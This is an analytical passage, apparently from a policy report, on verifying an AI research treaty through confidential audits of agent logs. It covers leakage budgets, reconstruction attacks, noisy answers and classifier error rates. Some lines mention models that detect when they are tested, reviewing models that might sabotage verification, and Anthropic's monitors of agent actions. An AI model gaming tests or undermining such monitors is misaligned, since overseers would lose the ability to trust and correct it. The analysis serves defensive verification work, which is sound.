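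The 2014 paper tested the idea in computer simulations. Two years later, Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico tried it with real neutrons, using metal cubes instead of warheads. Their detectors contained no electronics and recorded neutrons as bubbles in a gel. The test could tell matching objects from different ones without revealing their shape or composition.

The method works because warheads of one type are nearly identical. Prohibited research sessions may have nothing in common, so the verifier would have no reference session to compare them against.

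*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) uses proofs about records instead of measurements. Each warhead gets a "Warhead Passport", a chain of cryptographic commitments covering its whole life, and the state answers periodic challenges. Short zero-knowledge proofs show that the records comply with the treaty's limits without revealing the rest of the data. The implementation combines American and Russian hash functions, much as Philippe and colleagues had suggested for North Korea, and prevents either state from rewriting old entries.

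Perry and Zhukov aim to make intrusive physical inspections unnecessary. But a proof about passports cannot show that every warhead has one, or that the warhead a passport describes exists, so someone would still have to find and count the warheads.

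## How much repeated yes-or-no answers reveal

Guarded rooms, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can all limit what the verifier receives to a single word, such as "compliant". But even one word reveals something about the log, and a verifier could ask millions of questions over the life of an agreement. The two sides therefore need a way to add up what the answers reveal, and a query budget, an agreed limit on the number of questions.

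### Forty questions, 80 bits

A bit is the amount someone learns from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Suppose the verifier asks K questions with A possible answers each. It can receive at most Aᴷ different sequences of answers, so it can sort the possible logs into at most Aᴷ groups. In bits, the limit is

leakage ≤ log₂(Aᴷ) = K × log₂ A

The verifier cannot learn more than one bit per yes-or-no answer, even by choosing each question based on earlier answers, because those answers determine the next question and the number of possible answer sequences stays the same. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves the corresponding limit for programs that turn a hidden input into a visible output. A program reaches it only if the hidden input alone determines the output and every output is equally likely. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information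 Exfiltration* also counts bits, but to limit what a host could smuggle out.

In Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor in an enclave answers each of the verifier's questions with one of four permitted words, so each answer reveals at most two bits. An audit of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. But the verifier's software asked more than 40 questions in seven of Rowstron's 21 test audits. The longest audit took 54, which would raise the limit to 108 bits.

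| Secret | Bits needed | Audits of 80 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights of two terabytes | 16 trillion | 200 billion |
| A 256-bit key | 256 | 4 |
| A random password of eight letters and digits | 48 | 1 |
| Which of 1,000 known methods a session used | 10 | 1 |
| Whether an experiment worked | 1 | 1 |

The limit protects weights completely. Rowstron argues that it also protects 256-bit keys, which is true for a single audit, since 176 bits would remain to guess. But a verifier could ask "Is the first bit of the secret key 1?", continue through the key, and resume at the next audit. Four audits would cover the whole key, but three would be enough in practice because a laptop could quickly try the 65,536 remaining possibilities.

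To get two bits from each answer, the verifier would have to trick the auditor into using "unsure" and "error" as code words. The filter on answers would not stop this, because it permits "true", "false", "unsure" and "error". With only true-or-false answers, the verifier would need seven audits, or six audits and a short search.

The number of yes-or-no answers needed to extract an idea depends on how many candidates the verifier already has in mind. Suppose it has a numbered list of 1,000 ways to shrink a model's working memory. It asks whether the engineer's method is among numbers 1 to 500, then halves the remaining list with each answer. Ten answers are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A cap on bits, like a cap on outgoing data, therefore protects large amounts of data better than it protects ideas. A rival that has already thought of the method may want to know only whether it worked,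 which takes a single question.

The total number of bits leaked also doesn't show how unevenly a secret can leak. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) discusses the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith's comparison of two programs that handle a 32-bit secret. The first reveals the whole secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise. The second always reveals the last five bits and never the rest. The first leaks about 4.2 bits on average and the second leaks 5, but only the first ever reveals the whole secret.

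### Screening the questions

Most answers reveal much less than the maximum. If a yes-or-no question gets "yes" with probability p, the answer carries on average

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits.

A yes-or-no answer reveals one bit on average if the verifier considers both answers equally likely. If the verifier expects "compliant" 99 percent of the time, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, so 40 such questions would reveal about 3.2 bits instead of 40. Each "compliant" reveals only about 0.014 bits, while each "not compliant" reveals 6.6 bits.

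A question is therefore safe to ask if every lawful session would get the same answer, because the verifier then learns only whether the host complied. "Did the agent train a model larger than the agreement allows?" is safe by this rule. "Did the agent change how the model stores its working memory?" is not, because the answer would be yes for some lawful sessions and no for others. Many questions fall in between. If 5 percent of lawful sessions involved training a model, "Did the agent train a model?" would reveal about 0.29 bits each time.

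The rule's weakness is that its probabilities depend on what the verifier already believes. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a password check. If the password is a random 64-bit string, one guess reveals about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average. If the guesser has other information that makes the guess right half the time, the same check reveals a full bit. A host cannot know what a rival's intelligence service has found out, so the budget should count each question as revealing the full log₂ A bits, with screening as an additional safeguard.

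Rowstron suggests that the host could approve each question before the auditor answers it. This would protect an honest host, but a guilty one could veto the questions that would expose it. Settling the questions and the definition of prohibited research before the quarter began would limit such vetoes.

### Rebuilding a log from counts

Some compliance questions concern totals, such as how many sessions served the armed forces or whether that number exceeded some limit. An exact count among 1,000,000 sessions reveals up to 20 bits. A verifier who can choose the limit can learn the same count from 20 yes-or-no questions, each halving the range of possible values. The same method works against zero-knowledge proofs. If experiments used 90 chip-hours, a proof that they used less than 100 doesn't reveal the total, but seven proofs with caps chosen by the verifier would reveal it exactly.

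Counts over overlapping groups can expose single sessions. If the verifier knows how many of sessions 1 to 1,000 were military and how many of sessions 1 to 999 were, subtraction reveals the status of session 1,000. The host could add a random error to each count, but in 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that small errors do not protect the records once enough counts have been released.

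A column of zeros and ones can record, for example, whether each session was military. An attacker asks how many ones a chosen group of sessions contains and gets an answer that is wrong by at most E. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) restates the result that an attacker with answers for every possible group can rebuild the column with at most 4E mistakes.

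The attacker searches for any column whose counts are within E of all the answers. This column may mark some sessions as military although they were not. The attacker has an answer for exactly that group, and it is within E of both the column's count and the true count, which is zero. The group therefore contains at most 2E sessions. The same limit applies to military sessions that the column marks as non-military. With 1,000 sessions and errors of up to 10 in each answer, at most 40 entries would be wrong.

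An attacker can reconstruct the data with far fewer questions than it would take to ask about every possible group among 1,000 sessions, which would be infeasible. According to *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011), Dinur and Nissim showed that an attacker needs on the order of n log² n questions if the errors in the answers are small compared with √n. For 1,000 sessions, that means tens of thousands of questions and errors well below 32. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) successfully applied the attack to Diffix, a query system that adds noise to its answers. In the paper's simulations, the size of the database made little difference to how well the reconstruction worked.

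*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a textbook's Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, under which too many overly accurate answers will destroy privacy. But *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) notes that many different databases may fit the same statistics, so an attacker often cannot tell which one is real. By the bit bound, recovering one secret bit for each of 1,000,000 sessions would take at least 50,000 exact counts.

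A treaty could therefore allow a few dozen counts each quarter without risking a full reconstruction, although the counts could still expose individual sessions. Allowing many more would make the answers too noisy to use, because the noise has to grow with the number of counts. As Dwork and Nissim summarize the result in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, the noise needed to protect a database makes it almost useless unless the number of questions grows more slowly than the database.

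### Why a noisy answer makes a poor verdict

Differential privacy, which grew out of this research, limits how much any one record can affect an answer. A method has a privacy loss of ε if changing one record multiplies the probability of any answer by at most eᵋ. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest such method is randomized response. The auditor gives the true answer with probability

p = eᵋ / (1 + eᵋ)

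and the opposite answer otherwise. The true answer is then exactly eᵋ times as likely as the false one. Losses add up, so K answers with a loss of ε each have a total loss of at most K × ε.

| Privacy loss per answer | Chance that the answer is true | Total loss over 40 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 50.6% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 4 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 40 |
| 4.6 | 99.0% | 184 |

Limiting the total loss over 40 questions to 1, a fairly strong level of protection, would make each answer barely more accurate than a coin toss. Adding fresh noise to each answer also fails if the verifier can repeat questions. At a loss of 1 per answer, the verifier could ask the same question 21 times, and the majority answer would be right about 99 percent of the time. To prevent this, the auditor would have to store its first noisy answer and repeat it, or count every repetition toward the total loss limit.

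Even if each answer were 99 percent accurate, the auditor in the example would wrongly report about 149 of the 14,866 sampled sessions as prohibited, along with the three that really were. A host with no prohibited project would get nearly the same result. A guilty host could dismiss any single accusation as noise, because the method is designed to make that excuse believable.

Noise works better on a total. Suppose the auditor counted the prohibited sessions among all 1,000,000 and added an error from a Laplace distribution, the usual choice for counts, with a scale of 10. Each session's privacy loss would be 0.1. If the agreement set the alarm at 100, a host with 200 prohibited sessions would escape detection about once in 44,000 quarters, and an honest host would trigger a false alarm just as rarely.

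That calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every prohibited session and never flags a lawful one. If it wrongly flagged one lawful session in 1,000, about 1,000 false alarms would hide the 200 real ones unless both sides knew the error rate very precisely. Even if they knew it, a prohibited project of ten sessions would go undetected. The error would have to come from a joint random draw so that neither side could choose it.

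### Lists, lifetime limits, combined answers and refusals

A fixed list of questions prevents the verifier from using one answer to choose the next question. In Rowstron's tests, the verifier's software turned five broad questions into 38 narrow ones on average, choosing them as it went. This works equally well for following up on a suspicious detail and for finding out which method on a list the host uses. With five fixed questions per session, the verifier can do neither. As with the instructions for a summarizing model, drawing the questions at random from an agreed pool would make it harder for the host to word its logs to suit them.

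Lifetime budgets prevent a verifier from stealing a key gradually over several audits. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) built such a budget for web assistants in *Answer-Only Disclosure*. A small model on the user's computer reads a private document, while a large cloud model that must not see the document helps write the answer. Software on the user's computer keeps a ledger of how far the document has shifted the answer from what it would have been without it, and stops using the document once the budget runs out. Because the budgets for separate answers add up, the paper recommends one ledger per document.

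Protecting a short secret takes a very small budget. Yuan and colleagues measure the budget in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. With a budget of 4 nats, their guarantee still allows an attacker up to a 34 percent chance of guessing a six-digit code, compared with one in a million for a blind guess. Limiting that chance to 0.1 percent would require a budget of 0.006 nats. Small budgets also made the system much less useful. On math problems whose numbers were private, a budget of 16 nats or less left the system almost as inaccurate as the cloud model working without the numbers.

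For agent logs, keeping a separate ledger of questions for each session would allow the verifier too many. The same idea may run through all 200 sessions of a project, and the verifier could ask one question about each. The ledger would have to cover the whole project, but the host decides which sessions belong to which project, and it could merge projects to use up the verifier's questions sooner. Rowstron's auditor keeps no record of past audits, so someone else would have to keep the ledger. The host could do it, since it issues the ticket for each audit, as long as the verifier kept its own copy.

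Combining the results from many sites into one answer saves the most bits. If 50 sites were all compliant, the verifier would receive one "yes" instead of 50. After a "no", it would need up to six more questions, each halving the set of sites to search, to find a single failing site. But errors accumulate across sites. If the auditor wrongly failed an honest site 1 percent of the time, the combined answer for 50 honest sites would be "no" in 39 percent of quarters.

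The host could also refuse questions that narrow the candidate methods too far, but a careless refusal reveals the answer. Suppose the verifier has 16 candidates left, and the host refuses to give any answer that would leave fewer than ten. The verifier asks whether the method is one of four particular candidates. The host would answer "no", since that leaves 12 candidates, but would refuse to answer "yes", since that leaves only four. The verifier can therefore infer from a refusal that the answer is "yes".

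Simulatable auditing, a technique from computer science, bases refusals only on what the verifier already knows, so the verifier can predict every refusal and learns nothing from it. The host would refuse a question if any possible answer, true or not, would leave fewer than ten candidate methods. Starting from 1,000 candidates, the verifier could get six halving answers before the host refused all further questions about the method. However, the host would have to guess how many candidates the verifier started with, and a verifier with good intelligence might have started with 50.

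### What leaks outside the answers

The bit bound covers only what the two sides count as an answer, which leaves out how long the auditor takes to reply. In a test of his own code, Rowstron asked the auditor six simple factual questions. One answer took 16 seconds and two consultations of the files, while another took 126 seconds and 13 consultations. A verifier that timed answers to the nearest second could distinguish 111 durations in that range, which could reveal up to 6.8 bits, more than three times as much as the answer itself. Rowstron expects varying internet delays to blur these differences, but a verifier could average out the delays over many questions. The fixed response times he suggested would remove the timing signal.

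"Unsure" can also reveal information, for example if the auditor uses it mostly for sessions with unusual code. Merging "unsure", "error" and "false" into a single "not confirmed" would cut the limit for 40 questions from 80 bits to 40. The verifier could no longer tell a violation from a malfunction, and would have to follow up on both.

Messages sent while the system prepares an answer may leak more than the answer itself. In many designs for web assistants, a small model sends drafts to a cloud model, which corrects them. Yuan and colleagues hid a six-digit code in private documents and asked for it 48 times. The finished answers never contained the code, but in five tests the cloud model had already received all six digits in rejected drafts. Sending the cloud model only words from the finished answer fixed this. Rowstron's prototype had a similar weakness, because its auditor queried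 a model outside the enclave.

### Verifiers who pool their answers

If ten allied states each had an 80-bit budget for the same host, together they could learn 800 bits. The agreement should therefore set one budget for each host's records, shared by all verifiers. It would be simpler to give all verifiers the same answers to one shared set of questions, since they would learn nothing more by pooling identical answers.

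An article in War on the Rocks on monitoring the computing power used for AI training warns that a series of compliance statements could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A verifier could combine even a narrow result with information on power use, satellite images, hiring and publications as evidence of when the laboratory will finish its next model. The verifier can also keep old answers and analyze them later with better AI. The article proposes a requirement it calls filterability, under which the host could check what the verifier had collected, kept and disclosed. It describes the possibility of achieving this against a state as conjecture.

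### A budget for 50 sites and ten years

Suppose the agreement covers 50 data centers like the one in the example and lasts ten years, which makes 2,000 quarterly checks. In the table, a "sampled session" is one of the 14,866 sessions the auditor reads at each site every quarter.

| What the verifier receives | Answers in ten years | Most it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 40 four-way answers on every sampled session | 1.2 billion | 297 megabytes |
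| One yes or no on every sampled session | 30 million | 3.7 megabytes |
| 40 four-way answers per site each quarter | 80,000 | 20 kilobytes |
| One yes or no per site each quarter | 2,000 | 250 bytes |
| One yes or no for all sites each quarter | 40 | 5 bytes |

Even the largest of these totals is a tiny fraction of a two-terabyte model, but it could hold about 1.5 million research ideas of 200 characters each. The 20 kilobytes in the middle row could hold only 100 such ideas, but could identify 16,000 methods if each were picked from a list of 1,000 candidates, which takes about ten bits.

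To limit disclosure, an agreement might allow one yes-or-no answer per site each quarter and keep a reserve of bits for following up on failures. If one in 100 of 2,000 checks over ten years failed, the 20 follow-up audits would use 1,600 bits, for a total of 3,600 bits, or 450 bytes. The reserve would need its own limits, or the verifier could use all of it on the rival laboratory that interested it most. A limit of five bits per project, for example, would still leave about 31 of the verifier's 1,000 candidate methods possible.

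Giving so few answers would require a very accurate auditor. If 14,866 verdicts were combined into one, and an honest site were to fail in only 1 percent of quarters, the auditor could wrongly flag no more than about one lawful session in 1.5 million. The sample would contain only about three prohibited sessions, so ignoring a few flags could mean missing all of them. If the auditor instead read all 1,000,000 sessions and raised the alarm at 100 flags, it could wrongly flag one lawful session in 20,000, about 50 in all, and still detect the 200 prohibited sessions. The subjective answers in Rowstron's experiment often changed between runs and fell far short of both standards.

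## Whether a confidential query can show that research was prohibited

An answer of "not compliant" is useful only if it means that the host broke the rules. To support that conclusion, a query needs:

- a definition of prohibited research that both sides accepted beforehand;
- a test that compares the record with the definition;
- a known error rate for the test;
- evidence that other states can check.

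Hashes, enclaves and guarded rooms can show that an agreed program read an unaltered record. They can't determine what counts as prohibited or ensure that the program's result is correct.

### What the draft agreement would prohibit

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 restricts research that would "materially advance" the world toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It also restricts research that would undermine verification. The draft lists four kinds:

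- training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI, or dramatically cut the computing power needed to build it;
- methods for training models outside monitored data centers or for evading the limits on computing power;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays lawful if it does not advance general abilities. A division of the agreement's technical body decides which restricted research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring, and may later move the boundary or change the definition. Scher and colleagues compare the division to the American agency that decides what counts as a nuclear secret.

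The engineer who wanted to run a model on fewer chips used an agent to improve the way a finished model runs. The list covers only training methods, so her session is lawful under the article's text. But Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the ban would also need to cover advances in the algorithms that models use when they run, which would probably restrict her session. An auditor could not resolve this conflict by reading her log more closely, because it comes from the wording of the article and the notes.

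Words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" are also too vague to measure with a query. The Institute for Progress (IFP) leaves open which automated research activities to slow down and at what threshold. It hopes that concrete thresholds would help people who disagree about the pace of AI reach a compromise, since those who expect no dramatic speedup would not expect any threshold to be crossed.

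If the division moves the boundary in June, the verifier should still judge a session from March by the definition that both sides committed to at the time.

### Four ways to draw the line

| Prohibited research is research that... | How well a query can test this without showing the content | Prohibited work it would miss | Lawful work it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses more than a set amount of computing power | Well: the test is a sum and a comparison | Small experiments | Large experiments for lawful applications |
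| involves a listed type of experiment | Fairly well, if the list describes observable actions | Experiments disguised as something else | The same actions done for a lawful purpose |
| uses a new method | Poorly: someone has to judge what is new | New uses of old methods | Methods that the host already had but never published |
| raises a model's abilities | Well for the test score, poorly for its cause | Failed or unfinished research | Gains from permitted training |

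Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence, so they use the amount of computation as a proxy. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². This proxy is weak for research because many algorithmic innovations take no more than about 10²¹ operations. At the chip speed the draft assumes, one server with eight H100s could perform that many in about 35 hours.

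Computing power becomes a better test later in a project. Scher points to evidence that several of the most important innovations have different benefits at small and large scale, so a developer must test them in larger experiments before relying on them. A compute rule might therefore detect a host applying a prohibited discovery even if it did not detect the discovery itself.

Defining prohibited research by type of experiment suits an AI auditor best because the questions can be factual, and Rowstron's auditor was dependable on factual questions but inconsistent on subjective ones. An auditor could ask whether the agent trained a model, changed the code that updates the model's weights, and compared the result with an unchanged version. But the answers may not reveal the research's purpose, and the same change to training code could be lawful in a model that detects tumors and prohibited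 in a general-purpose one.

A test for novelty needs a list of what is already known. Scher proposes checking that every algorithm in a monitored training run was either known before or irrelevant to frontier AI. A public list would omit the host's own secret methods, so the auditor would flag a technique that the developer had used for years. The host could avoid this by committing to a list of its secret methods when the agreement began and letting only the auditor read it. But it would then have an incentive to list every untested idea its researchers could think of.

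A verifier can measure gains in capability by testing the model, without using the logs. Scher wants outsiders to look for gains that the permitted computing power and methods cannot explain. He notes that researchers have no good basis for predicting how much a given input should improve a model, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. He thinks such results can only show that further investigation is needed. Experts also disagree about the size of the gains over the same period. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests put its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend line, while as of August 2026 independent tests by the research organization Epoch AI showed no recent speedup.

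Another of Scher's mechanisms could avoid some of these judgments. High-risk organizations would register their research plans with the authorities before starting, and software could do most of the screening. The auditor would ask whether a session matched an approved plan, which is closer to checking code against a paper than to judging whether the code is novel. A violation would mean that either the authorities had misjudged the plan or someone had evaded the register. However, the plans would contain secrets, and Scher warns that it is hard to foresee where a line of research will lead.

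### Code review, inference classifiers and records on request

Scher's catalog divides the 28 mechanisms by target. Eight would help detect secret projects, 12 would monitor declared organizations, five would check how declared chips are used, and three would stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. For declared organizations, he expects the most from automated methods that involve a human only when necessary, and he considers code review and inference monitoring the best of these.

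Scher sees two difficulties with having a model review all of a declared organization's code and report only what bears on compliance:

- Inspectors have to confirm that the right review happens every time. Commitments would help, but only with code that the host had logged.
- The reviewing model has to be skilled, resistant to manipulation and not itself trying to sabotage verification. No hash can establish any of this.

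Inference classifiers, which scan a model's prompts and outputs, would have to cover every model capable of prohibited research. Many AI companies already use them to block other prohibited uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to outside inspectors that every request went through the classifier would be much harder. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, the method would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

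Records submitted on request are weaker evidence than resident auditors would provide, but they are easier to introduce. Scher suggests comparing them with things outsiders can verify, such as product releases. A new product with an ability that no recorded session could explain would be a good reason to issue a challenge.

All three could also harm lawful research. Scher warns that without safeguards, governments could use the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. A vague definition of prohibited research would make both easier, since the host could not show that its research was allowed.

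### When most of the flags are wrong

Suppose both sides agree on a definition, and a classifier checks all 1,000,000 sessions in the example, catching 95 percent of the prohibited sessions and wrongly flagging 1 percent of the lawful ones. It would flag 190 of the 200 prohibited sessions and 9,998 lawful ones, so only about one flag in 54 would be correct.

In general, with N sessions of which K are prohibited, a catch rate s and a false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are right is

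sK / (sK + f × (N − K))

| Lawful sessions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right, with 200 prohibited sessions | Flags that are right, with 10 prohibited sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,998 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 16% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 66% | 8.7% |
| 0.0002% | 2 | 99% | 83% |

If false alarms were cut to one lawful session in 10,000, about two flags in three would be correct for a host running a prohibited project like the one in the example. An honest host would still receive 100 flags, all of them wrong. If one host in ten ran such a project, only about one flag in six across all hosts would be correct.

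Errors can also be concentrated in one kind of session, which the average error rate doesn't show. Suppose 20,000 of the lawful sessions involve controlled research, which resembles prohibited research, and the classifier wrongly flags 10 percent of those and 0.01 percent of the rest. It would raise about 2,100 false alarms, and only one flag in 12 would be right. Nearly all the false alarms would come from controlled research, which the developer most wants to keep secret.

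If two different classifiers made independent mistakes, counting only the sessions that both flagged would cut a 1 percent false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent and still catch about 180 of the 200 sessions. But two AI models may well share mistakes, especially about borderline research.

Measuring such low error rates takes a lot of work. To be 95 percent confident that a classifier wrongly flags no more than one lawful session in 10,000, the two sides would have to test it on about 30,000 lawful sessions with no false alarms. Someone would first have to confirm that the sessions were lawful, which would take about 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. Testing for an error rate of one in 500,000 would require about 1.5 million sessions, more than the data center runs in a quarter.

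Measuring the catch rate takes far fewer tests. If the classifier flagged all 59 prohibited sessions in a test, both sides could be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 95 percent of sessions like those. But the verifier would have to stage these sessions, and a guilty host would look for disguises that the verifier had not thought of.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, already has to filter logs on this scale, though it looks for dangerous behavior by its agents rather than prohibited research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one system checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and sends about 50 of the most serious to humans. Business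 Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 are flagged.

Humans thus see about one flagged transcript in 2,000. At that ratio, inspectors in the example would read about five of the 10,188 sessions that the less accurate classifier flagged. If the automated review between the classifier and the inspectors chose no better than chance, the probability that at least one of the five was prohibited would be only 9 percent. A good review would give the inspectors five prohibited sessions. Mint gives no accuracy figure for Anthropic's review, and a low flag rate is not evidence of a low error rate.

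### How Anthropic sorted its own research

Anthropic has also used AI to sort research work by whether people or AI did it. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The index draws on Slack messages and other internal records and uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

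By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, which means Claude did at least large parts of the task under close human direction. None of the work Anthropic measured reached AL5.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings. According to Business Today, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The index is a prototype. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic believes any frontier model developer could reproduce it with its own data and a third party to validate the results.

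If the rating model mistakenly rates as many tasks too high as too low, the index's total of 26 percent stays correct. But a finding that research was prohibited concerns particular sessions, where such errors do not cancel out. The index also measures how much of the work Claude did, not whether the research was prohibited.

Anthropic's breakdown of its computing power is closer to what a treaty would need, because it sorts research by subject. In one week of July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, and the share was about 12 percent for research driven by AI itself. Business Today notes that Anthropic considers the estimates conservative. But under a treaty that exempted safety research, a host would have an incentive to label as much work as possible as safety.

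Surveying researchers is not an easy substitute for reading their logs. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. The reviewers thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. They criticized its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited their own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

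Six months later, METR's researchers returned with a high level of access to judge how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized their result as Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic was cooperating, and the question covered the whole company, while most queries about one session would be narrower. Still, if people who can read the records cannot agree on what they show, a one-word answer from an enclave will not produce agreement.

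Reviews like these remain rare. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. That leaves little shared material to train or test a classifier for a treaty.

### Explaining an adverse answer

Scher gives the example of a code-reviewing model reporting that some code implements a novel training algorithm and is therefore restricted. This finding leaves out the proprietary details, but a rival would still learn that the host has a new training method and, if the finding names the session, when the host was working on it. The rival's intelligence services could use this to target their search.

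An answer of only "not compliant" would protect the research method but would not persuade other states. The host would deny the charge, and other states would have to choose between the host's word and the verifier's. They could not judge whether the auditor had misread the code, because neither side could show them the code or the auditor's reasons.

Explaining every flag would mostly expose the secrets of honest hosts. With one false alarm per 10,000 lawful sessions, an honest host running a million sessions a quarter would have 100 of them explained to its rival. Those would probably include some of its most valuable sessions, because they would be the ones that looked most like new training methods.

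Other states can make some checks without seeing the research. The log's hash should match the published root, and the classifier's hash should match the version that both sides approved. If the software gives exactly repeatable answers, a neutral state's computer in the guarded room could run the test again. The host's signature on each answer, as in Rowstron's design, would show that the host accepted the audit record. These checks prove that the agreed test gave the answer, but if the test misclassifies this kind of research, every rerun will repeat the mistake.

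The auditor could give a limited reason by naming the clause that the session broke. With four clauses, this would add at most two bits to the answer. Naming the clause would be enough for some rules, such as a ban on running models that are not on an approved list, because anyone can compare the model's hash with the list. But a finding that the session improved a training method would still depend on a judgment that outsiders cannot examine.

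The November assessment of Anthropic shows how this works between a company and an outside reviewer, METR. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected.

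Readers can accept conclusions on those terms if they trust the reviewers, who have no stake in a rival company. Rival states would not trust each other's verifiers in this way. Neither China nor the United States would accept a finding just because the other said that the secret evidence was convincing.

### Alarm or finding

The verifier could treat every adverse answer only as a reason to investigate further. Even the weak classifier is useful for this purpose, because a flagged session has a one in 54 chance of being prohibited, compared with one in 5,000 for a session picked at random. The verifier would not have to defend the answer before other states, so the auditor would not have to explain it.

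Alarms still cause problems when most of them are false. At 100 alarms per site each quarter, 50 sites would produce 5,000, and each follow-up might expose a lawful session. The verifier might soon stop taking them seriously. It could instead act only on an unusual total, such as the roughly 290 alarms the example host would receive when an honest host would expect 100. But a lawful project that resembled prohibited research could produce the extra 190 by itself.

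The first argument for treating answers as findings is deterrence. If no answer counts as proof, a guilty host can dismiss each alarm as an expected error and continue the research while the two sides argue. An agreement that fixes in advance what an answer means and what consequences follow gives the host a reason to comply. These terms are also easier to agree on before anyone knows whom an answer will hurt.

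A confidential query can support a finding that research was prohibited only if the rule requires no judgment. Examples are a cap on computing power, a list of approved models or a duty to register experiments. Anyone with the right hashes and meter readings can repeat the test for these rules, and the reason for the finding reveals little about the research. Queries about novelty, purpose or significance cannot support a finding, at least with auditors as inconsistent as those that researchers have tested so far. Their answers should count only as reasons to investigate further.

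States that wanted findings could write simpler, broader rules. An agreement might prohibit any session that trains a model without a registered plan, whatever its size or purpose. This would cover the small experiments that compute thresholds miss, and the auditor would never have to decide whether a method was new. But if 5 percent of the lawful sessions in the example trained a model, the host would have to match about 50,000 sessions a quarter to registered plans, and many of those sessions would be unrelated to frontier AI.

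## Refusals, disputes and how much exposure states will accept

If an adverse answer is only a reason to investigate, the host and the verifier have to agree in advance on how to investigate. The investigation could follow fixed steps, each revealing a little more than the last, and end as soon as the verifier's doubts are resolved.

### One alarm, five steps

Suppose the classifier flags the session in which the engineer's agent worked on a finished model's memory of the text it has processed. The verifier knows only the session's number and the answer "not compliant".

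| Step | What it newly exposes | Who decides | What a refusal implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second confidential query | One or two bits per answer | Nobody: it follows automatically | Probable guilt, because the answer gives away almost nothing |
| Redacted record | Time, compute used and whatever else the host leaves visible | The host, within agreed limits | Little, if the host offers other evidence instead |
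| Larger sample | Redacted records of related sessions | A joint random draw, within a quota | A breach, because the host agreed to answer challenges |
| Neutral panel | The whole session to the panelists, a short report to the verifier | Both sides, who approve the panelists | Strong suspicion, unless the host objects only to certain people |
| Full opening | The whole session to the rival | The council that governs the agreement | A dispute between governments |

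An honest host could face about 100 false alarms a quarter. A second auditor built on a different model might clear 90 of them, disclosing 100 bits if it answered only yes or no. Sessions that confuse one model tend to confuse another, so the engineer's session could easily be among the ten that remain.

The host redacts the five fields that contain her idea or customers' documents. The commands might still show that the agent loaded a finished model and never started a training run. That would be enough to show compliance if the rule banned only new training methods.

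If it isn't enough, the verifier can ask whether the session belongs to a larger project. Suppose the host filed it under a project of 2,000 sessions that included all 200 prohibited ones. A random sample of 29 records would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one prohibited session. The drawback is that the verifier would also inspect 29 sessions by colleagues who did nothing to cause the alarm. A host that had scattered its 200 prohibited sessions across many projects would probably pass this check.

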